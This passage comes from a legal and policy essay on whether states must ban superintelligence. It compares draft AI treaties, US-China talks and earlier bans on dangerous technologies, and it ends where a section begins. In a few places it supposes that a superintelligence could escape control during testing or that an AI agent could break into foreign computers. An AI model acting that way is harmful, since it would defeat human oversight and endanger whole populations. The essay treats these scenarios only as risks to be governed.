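If nobody can control a superintelligence, this reply is convincing, and a government that understood the danger would not want to build one even if its rivals did. But governments may disagree about whether control is possible. One that expects to keep control will still think the race is worth winning, and one that is unsure may take the risk. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials could accept a double-digit percentage chance of losing control if the alternative were falling behind a rival. By comparison, before the first nuclear test in 1945, the physicist Arthur Compton would accept no more than a three in a million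 chance of igniting the atmosphere.

Browne has shown that states would share an interest in a ban if they agreed with him about the danger. Under his proposal, a country would also give up less military capability than the security argument suggests, because it would ban only superintelligence and could still build other AI for its armed forces.

A country can also reduce the risk from foreign AI projects by restricting its exports. Miotti points out that TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced AI chips, using machines that only ASML in the Netherlands builds, and that Nvidia in the United States designs most of them. The Netherlands could probably do more to slow a foreign project by withholding ASML's machines than by outlawing superintelligence at home. Miotti warns that this leverage may not last, because better algorithms and smaller chips could eventually make such projects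 too small to monitor.

### A worked example

Some invented numbers show how much a ban's value depends on other countries. Suppose that the total risk of an AI catastrophe is 5%, and that one country hosts 60% of the development that could cause it. If that country bans development, there are at least three possibilities:

- Risk falls in proportion to the development that stops. The ban leaves 5% × 0.4 = 2%.
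- Rivals speed up to take the lead. The ban leaves 4%.
- Rivals speed up, but the ban also brings a 30% chance of an international agreement that would leave a risk of only 1%. The expected risk is 0.3 × 1% + 0.7 × 4% = 3.1%.

The ban lowers the risk in all three cases, but the size of the reduction depends on how rivals react. If they speed up, the remaining risk doubles from 2% to 4%. A 30% chance of an agreement then lowers it by only 0.9 percentage points. That chance would have to be about 67% to bring the risk back down to 2%.

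A supporter of the security argument would say that 4% is far too low, because the ban would give the lead to a more reckless developer. If the risk without an agreement rose to 8%, the expected risk would be 0.3 × 1% + 0.7 × 8% = 5.9%, which is worse than with no ban. With a 30% chance of agreement, the ban stops being worthwhile once the risk without an agreement passes about 6.7%.

The example also assumes that the ban itself creates the chance of an agreement. If governments had the same 30% chance without a ban, the risk with no ban would be 0.3 × 1% + 0.7 × 5% = 3.8%, and the ban would reduce the risk by only 0.7 percentage points. A ban might even make an agreement less likely, since a country that had already stopped would have less to offer its rivals in return for stopping. Parliament could avoid this by passing a ban that took effect only when named rivals adopted their own, but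 the country's people would be no safer in the meantime.

None of these figures includes the danger of military defeat, which a government would have to weigh separately.

### A state's own share of the danger

A claimant under the European Convention would not have to prove that a national ban would prevent the catastrophe. In *E. and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2002), Scottish social workers had failed to check whether a man convicted of abusing his partner's children was still living with the family. Nobody could show that closer supervision would have stopped the abuse. The European Court of Human Rights found it sufficient that reasonable measures could have had "a real prospect of altering the outcome or mitigating the harm".

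The court applied this test to a global danger in *KlimaSeniorinnen*, the Swiss climate case. It said that each state is responsible for its own share of the effort whatever other states do, and it rejected the argument that one country's emissions are too small to matter. The Dutch Supreme Court had rejected a similar argument in *Urgenda*.

The International Court of Justice (ICJ) applied these ideas to all states on 23 July 2025, in a unanimous advisory opinion on climate change that the UN General Assembly had requested at Vanuatu's initiative. The court said that under customary law, a state must use all the means at its disposal to prevent activities under its jurisdiction or control from significantly harming the climate. The standard is due diligence, which is stringent here because the danger is so serious, and it requires more of states with more money and technology.

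A state's duty extends to the conduct of private companies, so it might break the law by failing to limit their emissions or by licensing fossil fuel exploration. The judges also rejected the argument that one state can't be held responsible for a harm that many have caused. Scientists can calculate each state's contribution, and an injured state can hold each wrongdoer responsible separately.

An advisory opinion is strong evidence of what the law is, although it does not bind states. For AI, it supports the claim that a government must supervise the laboratories on its own territory even if other laboratories operate abroad. It would also make it hard for the United States to argue that it owes no more care than a country with little money and few engineers.

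The opinion is a weaker basis for a duty to ban. The judges applied climate treaties and customary rules about the environment, and they could rely on decades of assessments by the UN's climate panel, which governments had approved. AI has no equivalent treaties, and experts still disagree about the danger. A tonne of carbon dioxide also does about the same harm wherever it comes from, so one country's cut helps unless emissions rise elsewhere because of it. Closing a laboratory, by contrast, may only delay a superintelligence if a foreign rival can build the same thing.

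Courts have considered similar arguments about other countries. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the US government said that growing emissions from China and India would probably cancel out any benefit from regulating American cars. The Supreme Court replied that a domestic cut would still slow the global increase. In *Gloucester Resources* (2019), an Australian company argued that customers would buy the same coal elsewhere if its coal mine was refused. The judge thought this too uncertain to justify the mine.

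An AI developer's claim that rivals would take its place is also a prediction, and a court could ask for evidence. But the developer may have better evidence than the coal company did, because several companies openly compete to build the most capable models. If a court accepted that a ban would make rivals speed up so much that the total risk rose, the ban would fail even the "real prospect" test.

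### Whether the duty is to negotiate

If a ban works well only when other countries join it, a state might instead have a duty to seek an international one. The ICJ's climate opinion partly supports this view. The judges held that customary international law requires states to cooperate in good faith against climate change, because no state can solve the problem alone. States do not have to agree a new treaty, but they must make genuine efforts towards some form of collective action.

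It is uncertain whether this duty covers AI. The UN Charter commits members to cooperate on international economic, social and health problems, but in very general terms. The court derived the more specific duty mainly from environmental law. An advocate could reasonably argue that the same logic applies to any grave danger that crosses borders, but no international court has yet applied it to AI.

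Even a clear duty to negotiate would not guarantee a ban. In a 1931 opinion on a railway between Lithuania and Poland, the ICJ's predecessor said that states with such a duty must pursue the talks as far as possible but need not reach agreement. In *North Sea Continental Shelf* (1969), the ICJ added that the talks must be meaningful, so neither side may insist on its own position without considering any change. A government that refused even to discuss limits on superintelligence might breach this standard, but one that attended every meeting, studied the proposals and explained why it preferred safety testing probably would not.

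Friendly statements also don't easily create a duty to negotiate. Bolivia, which lost its coastline to Chile in a nineteenth-century war, argued that decades of Chilean promises and diplomatic exchanges obliged Chile to negotiate Bolivia's access to the Pacific. In 2018 the ICJ rejected this argument by 12 votes to 3, because the exchanges did not show that Chile had intended to bind itself legally.

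National courts also give governments wide discretion over diplomacy. Rudolf Hess, Hitler's former deputy, was serving a life sentence in an Allied prison in Berlin when he asked Germany's Federal Constitutional Court in 1980 to make the government do more to secure his release. The court accepted that the state had a duty to protect its citizens abroad, but let the government decide which diplomatic steps to take.

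A state with a duty to negotiate would still have a duty to act at home. In *Neubauer*, the German court said that the constitution requires the state to seek an international solution to climate change, and that the state cannot use other countries' emissions as an excuse for doing nothing about its own. Similar duties for AI would require a small country to supervise any laboratories it has and press for an international agreement. Browne's plan for Britain also combines domestic action with negotiation, but he wants a ban at home rather than supervision.

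### Two draft treaties

Two detailed drafts show what states could negotiate. Miotti's 2023 treaty and the agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 both set computing thresholds.

| | 2023 draft | 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | Systems above 10^24 operations; AGI and superintelligence by name | Training above 10^24 operations; further training of existing models above 10^23; research that advances towards superintelligence |
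| Allowed on conditions | 10^21 to 10^24 operations, with safeguards | 10^22 to 10^24 operations, with approval from American and Chinese inspectors |
| Control of chips | States report how many they have and where | Any group more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips must be in a monitored facility |
| Who checks | An agency that states promise to negotiate | A technical body under a council of the United States and China, plus both countries' own intelligence |

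The 2023 draft leaves much of the checking for later. States would report their own hardware and promise to negotiate rules for outside investigators as well as the agency itself. They would also have to test emergency plans for halting a dangerous training run and report suspected violations to the UN Security Council.

The 2025 draft, by Scher and colleagues, is much stricter. It would have governments find existing chips through sales records, power use, spying and whistleblowers. Sixteen H100 chips cost about 500,000 dollars in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals but every serious AI company. Before any training run between the two thresholds, inspectors from both countries would have to be on site and agree in writing, and developers could use only approved methods. People could keep using existing models, but companies could not train a new one on the scale of DeepSeek-R1,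 a Chinese model that took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train.

The restrictions on research are the most controversial part of the 2025 draft. It includes them because better algorithms reduce the computation needed to reach a given level of ability. According to one estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, the amount needed falls to a third of its previous level each year. At that rate, a system that takes 10^24 operations today would take fewer than 10^22 in a little over four years, and its developers would no longer have to report it. States could keep lowering the thresholds, but eventually they would have to monitor ordinary computers.

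Scher and colleagues admit that their proposed agreement would give up useful AI, end the American lead, risk exposing secrets during inspections and create powers that an authoritarian government could abuse. They think the halt might have to last for decades. They concede that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt the agreement, so they suggest starting with confidence-building and transparency.

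Such inspections would partly answer the complaint that a moratorium would be unenforceable. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves support inspections, and think the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand them. They disagree with Scher's group mainly about whether states would keep to a halt without that threat, though the 2025 draft allows its members to disrupt a project if sanctions fail.

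### Talks between the United States and China

Neither treaty would be effective without both the United States and China. The two governments are discussing AI risk, but by late November 2026 they had not announced any limit on development.

At a summit in Washington in September, Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed to hold a regular dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. The Americans call the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", but the Trump administration uses "superintelligence" to mean AI in general.

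Experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected the channel to cover events such as an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country, or an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. One of them, Paul Triolo, said each government would first need a system requiring its own companies to report serious incidents. The experts did not expect the talks to produce comprehensive rules on AI. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought September's modest results might be close to the most the two countries could manage.

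In a speech on 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Six days later, the United States restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and China objected, as Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said the two countries should ensure that AI always stays under human control. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global regulation of AI at the same gathering. Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. He added that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (Rediff,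 *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026).

This agreement concerns how armies use AI, so a company could build a superintelligence without breaking it. It would probably not legally bind either country, since the public evidence for it is an American minister's television interview. China wants the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. That position is hard to reconcile with Trump's opposition to global rules.

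Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Their talks could lead to the confidence-building that Scher and colleagues recommend as a first stage. But the worked example's 30% chance of an agreement that cuts the risk to 1% looks optimistic for the next few years, and a government that justified a national ban mainly by the prospect of such an agreement would have little evidence to cite.

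## How existing bans on dangerous technologies came about

Governments have banned several technologies that could kill large numbers of people, and advocates of a ban on superintelligence often cite these bans. They show that states can agree to give up something dangerous. But they support a legal duty to ban general AI only if states adopted them because the law already required it, rather than simply because they thought a ban was a good idea.

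### Biological weapons

Japan spread plague and other diseases in China during the Second World War. The 1925 Geneva Protocol had already prohibited the use of biological weapons but let countries make and store them. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, also banned making and storing them. According to *Biological Weapons Convention*, a page by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, it was the first multilateral treaty to ban an entire category of weapons of mass destruction, and 189 states have joined it.

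Under Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention, governments promise never to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons themselves. Article IV, reproduced in UNODA's *National Implementation of the Biological Weapons Convention*, requires each party to "take any necessary measures to prohibit and prevent" these activities by others on its territory and anywhere else under its control.

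This is the kind of obligation premise 3 needs, because it requires a prohibition and covers development in private laboratories. It may also be stricter than due diligence. According to the University of Bradford's *National Implementation*, the EU has suggested that Article IV is an "obligation of result", which would mean a state could be in breach if someone made a weapon there despite the state's best efforts. States still choose the form of the law. Britain made developing biological weapons punishable by life imprisonment in 1974, while the United States passed its criminal statute only in 1990.

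The duty to ban biological weapons under Article IV of the Biological Weapons Convention binds states because they agreed to it. Negotiations gained momentum after President Nixon renounced American biological weapons in 1969. His advisers thought that the weapons were unreliable in battle, that poorer countries could copy them cheaply, and that a country with nuclear weapons did not need them. The drafters also had moral reasons, since the preamble calls the use of these weapons "repugnant to the conscience of mankind". But Article XIII lets a party withdraw if extraordinary events jeopardise its "supreme interests", which suggests the drafters did not believe that every state already had to ban these weapons.

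The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. A party that suspects cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. One of the five, the Soviet Union, secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme after joining the convention. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and it was 1992 before the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the military was responsible. Governments later drafted an inspection system, but the United States rejected it in 2001, saying that it would expose companies' secrets without catching cheats.

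A superintelligence ban without inspectors would be even more fragile. The Soviet programme was dangerous mainly if someone used the weapons or let them leak, whereas one secret superintelligence might be enough to cause the catastrophe the ban was meant to prevent.

### Chemical weapons

The harm from chemical weapons was beyond dispute before states banned them. Gas killed about 90,000 people in the First World War, and in 1988 an Iraqi chemical attack killed thousands of Kurdish civilians in Halabja. States signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1993, and it took effect in 1997. Article VII requires each party to prohibit people on its territory from making chemical weapons and to make doing so a crime.

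Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, governments declare their stocks and relevant factories, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons check them. In 2023 the United States destroyed the last declared stocks held by any party. Inspections do not detect every violation. Syria joined in 2013, and international investigators concluded that its forces used the nerve agent sarin in 2017.

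The Biological and Chemical Weapons Conventions both cover substances that also have peaceful uses. Chlorine, for example, can choke soldiers, but waterworks use it to disinfect drinking water. The drafters therefore defined a weapon partly by its purpose. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted use and holds a type and quantity consistent with that use.

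That solution would not work for superintelligence, because the danger that advocates of a ban describe does not depend on the developers' intentions. A company that built a superintelligence for a peaceful purpose, such as curing cancer, could still lose control of it.

### The Security Council's duty to prohibit

By 2004, governments worried that terrorists might obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Investigators had just exposed a network through which the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan sold nuclear technology abroad. In response, the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540* (2004) ordered all states to "adopt and enforce appropriate effective laws which prohibit any non-State actor" from making, acquiring, possessing, developing or using such weapons. The laws must also cover people who assist or finance these activities.

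The resolution binds every member of the UN, including those that never joined the weapons treaties. As a briefing by Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, explains, the Security Council declared the spread of these weapons a threat to international peace and security. That allowed it to act under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which gives it power to make binding rules. Several governments complained that the Council was behaving like a world legislature.

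International law can oblige all governments to prohibit private development of a technology, as UN Security Council Resolution 1540 does for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. But that obligation exists because the Council voted for it. The resolution does not mention the right to life, and its preamble relies on threats to peace.

The Security Council could adopt a resolution on superintelligence similar to Resolution 1540. It would need nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto, so the United States and China would both have to accept it. Resolution 1540 defines a non-state actor as one "not acting under the lawful authority of any State". If the new resolution copied this definition, it would stop a private company working on its own account, but arguably not a company building a superintelligence under a government contract.

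Resolution 1540 already applies to the use of AI to develop biological weapons. States must forbid their residents to develop these weapons, with or without AI. They must also control "related materials", which include technology on their own control lists that could be used to design such weapons. If a government listed an AI model that was good at designing pathogens, it would have to control the model's export. The resolution does not require states to ban general AI.

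### The nuclear bargain

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 bans most of its parties from acquiring nuclear weapons but lets the five states that had tested one before 1967 keep theirs. In return, Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and Article VI commits all parties to negotiate towards disarmament. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. North Korea joined but announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

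States bargained over the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, as governments usually do when they are free to refuse. Countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and wanted access to peaceful nuclear technology in return. Miotti's draft AI treaty borrows from this treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. It also promises to share the benefits of the safe technology, but it exempts no group of powerful states.

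Countries can ban nuclear weapons and still allow nuclear power partly because inspectors can measure how enriched uranium is. Most power stations use uranium enriched to 5% or less, while weapons typically need about 90%. AI has no comparable gap between harmless and harmful uses, because the skill that lets a model repair software also helps it find weaknesses to attack.

### Blinding lasers

In October 1995, governments banned laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, before any army was known to have adopted one. A Chinese company had advertised a portable model earlier that year, and the American military was developing its own. The ban is a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty on weapons that injure excessively or strike indiscriminately.

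The ban on blinding laser weapons supports the argument that states should act before the first disaster, although laboratory accidents had already shown that lasers could blind people. The protocol forbids using or transferring the weapons but not developing or producing them.

The talks leading up to the protocol also showed that a general rule may not settle whether a particular weapon is banned. The law of war had long prohibited weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, and some governments thought this rule already covered blinding lasers. US Army lawyers had concluded in 1988 that it did not. The protocol made it unnecessary to resolve this disagreement.

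### Weapons and the right to life

In paragraph 66 of General Comment 36, the UN Human Rights Committee came closest to deriving a technology ban from the right to life. It wrote that using weapons of mass destruction, or threatening to use them, is incompatible with respect for that right. According to the text reproduced by IALANA (2019), an association of lawyers against nuclear arms, states "must" also refrain from developing, producing, testing, acquiring and stockpiling such weapons, and must destroy those they have.

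The Committee objected to these weapons because they kill indiscriminately and can cause "destruction of human life on a catastrophic scale". An uncontrolled superintelligence could also fit that description. If the right to life forbids states to develop these weapons, an advocate can reasonably ask why it would permit them to develop such a superintelligence.

But paragraph 66 ends its list of duties with the words "all in accordance with their international obligations". A nuclear power could therefore argue that the paragraph adds nothing to the treaties it has signed. InDepthNews reports that the Committee also supported the paragraph with a footnote citing the biological, chemical and nuclear treaties. States had made those treaties before the Committee read them into the right to life, and no treaty on superintelligence exists.

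The drafting records suggest that the members of the UN Human Rights Committee were cautious. According to the minutes, one member was wary of asserting that the mere existence of weapons of mass destruction was a war crime or a crime against humanity, and the chair reminded everyone that the comment they were drafting was about the right to life and not about such weapons. A draft said that threatening or using the weapons "would in principle constitute" a crime against international law, but the final text says that it "may amount to" one.

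Paragraph 65 concerns autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. In the Committee's view, states should not develop and put into operation autonomous weapons that lack human compassion and judgement "unless it has been established that their use conforms with article 6" and other international law. According to further minutes of the UN Human Rights Committee, the rapporteur, Yuval Shany, reported in July 2016 that members could not agree on a sentence about new weapons. He added a reference to peacetime because police in Dallas had just used a robot to deliver a bomb that killed a gunman.

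*Towards an International Legal Framework for Lethal Artificial Intelligence* (Gomes Beirão and Wouters, 2024) points out that the Committee did not declare autonomous weapons unlawful in themselves. They are lawful if states can use them without violating the right to life.

Under paragraph 65, someone has to establish that a weapon is lawful before it goes into operation, so uncertainty counts against the developer. Advocates of an AI ban have struggled to find this burden of proof elsewhere in international law. However, the Committee used "should" in this paragraph and "must" in paragraph 66, and it was writing about weapons. Paragraph 65 would plausibly cover a superintelligence that an army built to choose targets, but it would not cover one that a company built to do research.

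### The World Court on nuclear weapons

In 1994 the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether the threat or use of nuclear weapons was ever lawful. Some governments argued that using them would violate the right to life in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. In its 1996 advisory opinion, the court agreed that this right still applies in wartime. But it held that whether a particular killing in war is arbitrary depends on the law of armed conflict, and cannot be "deduced from the terms of the Covenant itself".

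In 1996, the International Court of Justice found by 11 votes to 3 that neither treaties nor customary law comprehensively and universally prohibited the threat or use of nuclear weapons. It observed that states had so far outlawed weapons of mass destruction through specific agreements. The court thought that using nuclear weapons would generally violate the law of war, but could not decide whether it would do so in an extreme case of self-defence, with a state's survival at stake. The judges split 7 to 7 on this conclusion, which passed on the president's casting vote.

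The judges would not infer a complete prohibition even though nuclear weapons had already destroyed two cities, which is discouraging for a claimant who wants to derive a ban on superintelligence from general principles. A government that believed its survival depended on AI could also try to cite the court's uncertainty about self-defence, although the court was discussing the use of a weapon against an attacker and did not permit a government to endanger its own population.

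The court's last conclusion would help the claimant more. The judges held unanimously that states must negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament and bring those negotiations to a conclusion. This goes further than the usual duty to negotiate, which does not require an agreement. But the judges relied mainly on Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and states have signed no equivalent clause for AI.

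The duty to negotiate nuclear disarmament proved very difficult to enforce. In 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested 67 nuclear weapons between 1946 and 1958, sued all nine nuclear-armed states at the International Court of Justice for failing to negotiate. Only Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted the court's jurisdiction in advance, so only those three cases went ahead. The court dismissed all three in October 2016. It held that no legal dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands sued, because the three governments could not have known that it accused them of breaking the law. The judges split 8–8 in the British case, and the court's president cast the deciding vote.

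The judges never considered whether the three states had negotiated in good faith. Any country planning a similar case about AI should first state its legal complaint clearly to the other government, perhaps in a diplomatic note. States that wanted a complete ban on nuclear weapons wrote their own treaty in 2017. It binds only the countries that join, and no nuclear-armed state has joined.

### Autonomous weapons in late 2026

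In 2013, Christof Heyns, a UN expert on unlawful killings, recommended a moratorium on developing and using lethal autonomous robots. Governments have discussed these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons for more than a decade. On 4 September 2026, a group of government experts adopted by consensus a report with elements for a possible agreement, according to the Romanian report *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (Prompt Media, 2026). Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of this work.

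Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November and instead gave the experts two years to develop an agreement and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

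The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons decide by consensus, so any one of the 128 can block a proposal. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), activists accused Russia and the United States of preventing stronger language. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had supported a call for negotiations. If a general duty to protect life already required a ban, those states would presumably have said so instead of calling for negotiations on one.

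Infobae's *El CICR reclama un tratado internacional sobre armas autónomas* (2026) reports that the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross compared autonomous weapons with landmines and cluster munitions, which earlier treaties had banned or limited. The landmine and cluster munition treaties are encouraging in one respect, since willing states negotiated them outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, so no state could veto them. This route would be less useful for superintelligence if the United States and China stayed out.

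Countries have also started to leave the landmine treaty, including recent European withdrawals that ThePrint links to threats from Russia. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided in 2025 that they needed mines again to defend their territory. They saw the ban as a choice they could reverse, and they reversed it because of their duty to protect.

### Cloned and edited babies

Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in February 1997. She was the only success in 277 attempts, so trying the same with people would have been extremely dangerous for mothers and children. Less than a year later, before anyone had cloned a person, the Council of Europe opened for signature a protocol that prohibits any attempt to create a human being genetically identical to another, living or dead.

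The protocol supplements the Oviedo Convention, a 1997 treaty on medicine and human rights. Article 13 of the convention forbids altering a person's genome to change the genes of their descendants. About 30 countries are parties, but Britain and Germany never signed.

These treaties come from human rights law, which makes them attractive as precedents, but their drafters relied more on human dignity than on the duty to protect life. They thought it wrong to manufacture a copy of a person even if the child were healthy. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights goes further and bans reproductive cloning by name in Article 3, which shows that a rights document can prohibit a technology explicitly rather than leave judges to infer the ban from the right to life.

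Attempts at a worldwide ban on human cloning failed. Almost every government opposed cloning babies, but some wanted the treaty to also forbid cloning embryos for medical research, and others refused. In 2005 the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration instead, by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions. Governments negotiating a ban on superintelligence could easily have the same disagreement over whether it should also cover AGI.

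National laws are more uniform. *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* (Baylis et al., 2020) surveyed the policies of 106 countries and found that 75 prohibited using a genetically modified embryo to start a pregnancy, five of them with exceptions, and that none explicitly permitted it. Far fewer countries had a specific policy on editing embryos purely for laboratory research, which 23 prohibited and 11 allowed.

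Similar national laws do not by themselves create customary international law, since a parliament can ban gene-edited babies because voters find them repugnant, without thinking that international law requires the ban. A customary ban on superintelligence is much further off, because so far there are only bills to prohibit it.

These laws also draw a distinction that might be hard to copy in an AI law. A country can permit research on edited embryos but forbid using them to start a pregnancy, because an embryo in a dish cannot harm a population. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that twin girls had been born with genes he had edited. A Chinese court jailed him for three years for practising medicine illegally, and China later made implanting edited embryos a specific crime. The damage was limited to a few children. If a superintelligence could escape during laboratory testing,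 the law would have to stop its developers before that stage.

### Chemicals that destroy ozone

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer, which shields people from the sun's ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a large loss of ozone over Antarctica in 1985. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before they had the strongest evidence that CFCs had caused the Antarctic loss. Its preamble refers to "precautionary measures".

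The 1987 Montreal Protocol initially limited CFCs rather than banning them, requiring industrial countries to freeze consumption and then halve it by about the end of the century. As the evidence improved and companies found substitutes, governments tightened the rules to require those countries to end production by 1996, except for essential uses such as asthma inhalers. Poorer countries received extra time to comply and money from a special fund, and the parties restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Every UN member eventually joined.

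With the Montreal Protocol, governments acted against a serious danger before they had full proof, much as advocates of a ban want them to do with AI. They negotiated the agreement and paid some countries to take part. They first restricted ozone-depleting chemicals and later banned them, which was possible because ozone loss is gradual and scientists could measure how the remedy was working. A government that preferred to license AI first and ban it if the evidence grew worse could therefore cite the Protocol too. Opponents of that approach would have to show that superintelligence would leave no time for a later ban.

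### Mirror life

The case most similar to superintelligence is mirror bacteria. Many of the molecules in living things can take a left-handed or right-handed form, and all known life uses the same form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that such a bacterium might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants and have few natural predators, so it could spread widely and kill on an enormous scale. They thought building one was probably at least a decade away.

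"Confronting risks of mirror life", a 2024 paper in Science, recommended that nobody try to create mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence emerged that it would be safe, and that funders not fund such work. Some of the scientists who wrote it had previously hoped to create mirror cells themselves.

As with superintelligence, nobody has built a mirror bacterium, the argument that it would be dangerous is theoretical, and a mistake might be irreversible. But the scientists who warned about mirror bacteria appealed mainly to their colleagues' judgement, and did not claim that states were already breaking the law by allowing the work. The Biological Weapons Convention would cover a mirror bacterium built as a weapon, but probably not one that a biologist built out of curiosity.

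Mirror bacteria are also much easier to give up than more capable AI. The scientists wanted research to continue on individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as drugs, so halting work on the bacteria would sacrifice little. Companies have invested hundreds of billions of dollars in AI, and many of their leaders expect more capable systems to earn that money back.

### AI practices banned in Europe

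The EU already bans some AI. When lawmakers adopted the AI Act in 2024, Article 5 listed eight prohibited practices. They include:

- manipulating people with subliminal or deceptive techniques that cause significant harm;
- scoring people on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment;
- predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from a profile of them;
- collecting facial images indiscriminately from the internet to build recognition databases;
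- inferring employees' or pupils' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons.

The prohibitions in Article 5 of the EU AI Act have applied since February 2025, with fines of up to 35 million euros or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. They mostly cover selling a system, putting it into service and using it. They do not limit how capable a model may be, and a company may build one that could manipulate millions of people as long as nobody sells or uses it for that purpose.

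Lawmakers justified these bans partly on the grounds of fundamental rights, but they did not say that those rights required them. They negotiated the list, and police forces won exceptions to the rule against live facial recognition in public places. The Act requires the European Commission to consider every year whether the list needs changing. Lawmakers could add a capability limit by ordinary amendment, so the EU has a convenient way to ban superintelligence if they decide to.

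### Comparing superintelligence with the earlier bans

| Technology | Legal source | Harm shown before the ban | Clarity of definition | Means of checking | Benefits forgone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | 1972 convention; Resolution 1540 | Wartime attacks | Depends on purpose | No inspectors | Few |
| Chemical weapons | 1993 convention; Resolution 1540 | Mass deaths | Depends on purpose, with lists of chemicals | Declarations and inspectors | Few |
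| Nuclear weapons (most states) | 1968 treaty; Resolution 1540 | Two cities destroyed | Clear | Inspectors measure nuclear material | Deterrence; power stations allowed |
| Blinding lasers | 1995 protocol | Accidental injuries | Fairly clear | None | Few |
| Cloned or gene-edited babies | Oviedo Convention and protocol; national laws | Failed animal experiments | Clear | Oversight of clinics | Possibly some treatments |
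| CFCs | Montreal Protocol | Ozone loss, with the cause not fully proven | Very clear | Trade figures and air samples | Cheap, useful gases until substitutes arrived |
| Mirror bacteria | Scientists' appeal; no treaty | None | Clear | Difficult in small laboratories | Few known |
| Certain AI practices | Article 5, EU AI Act | Some documented abuses | Varies | National regulators | Some policing and commercial uses |
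| Superintelligence | Bills and draft treaties only | None; warning signs in weaker systems | Disputed | Chips are visible, capabilities are not | Potentially very large |

Governments have found biological weapons hard to inspect, partly because a biologist can grow a dangerous pathogen from a tiny sample with equipment that also makes vaccines. Superintelligence should be easier to monitor in this respect, because training a leading AI model takes huge numbers of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, a page on the website of the 2025 pro-ban book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that enforcement would therefore intrude on ordinary people no more than nuclear controls do.

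According to the same page, however, this might no longer be true in ten years, when people could perhaps do meaningful AI development on a laptop. An inspector who finds the hardware in a data centre also has to learn whether the operator is using the chips to answer customers' questions or to train a forbidden system.

The benefits lost to a ban are harder to compare. Most of the weapons in the table had little civilian value, and armies could give some of them up because they had other weapons. General AI might produce medicines, scientific discoveries and economic growth. CFCs are the best example of a banned product that people wanted, and the decisive change in that case was that industry found substitutes. Narrower AI systems might replace some of what a superintelligence would offer, but nobody knows how much.

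The most serious weakness in the analogy between these bans and a ban on superintelligence is that nobody can say exactly when a gradually improving model becomes one. By contrast, a customs officer can look up whether a gas is on the Montreal Protocol's list, and a doctor knows whether she has implanted an edited embryo. The AI treaty drafts use computing power as a substitute for a clear boundary, but any fixed number would soon become obsolete.

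The parties to the Montreal Protocol can tighten limits on chemicals it already covers by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of both rich and poor countries. The new limits bind every party without new ratifications. An AI treaty could let its members lower a computing threshold in the same way, but governments would first have to accept that they could be outvoted on a technology that several of them consider vital to their security.

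## Rights and benefits that weigh against a ban

Premise 4 is that no competing right or duty defeats the duty to prohibit. Scientists have a right to do research, companies own data centres, and sick people might live longer if AI finds new treatments. A state may limit most of these interests if the limit is proportionate to what it achieves.

### Freedom of research

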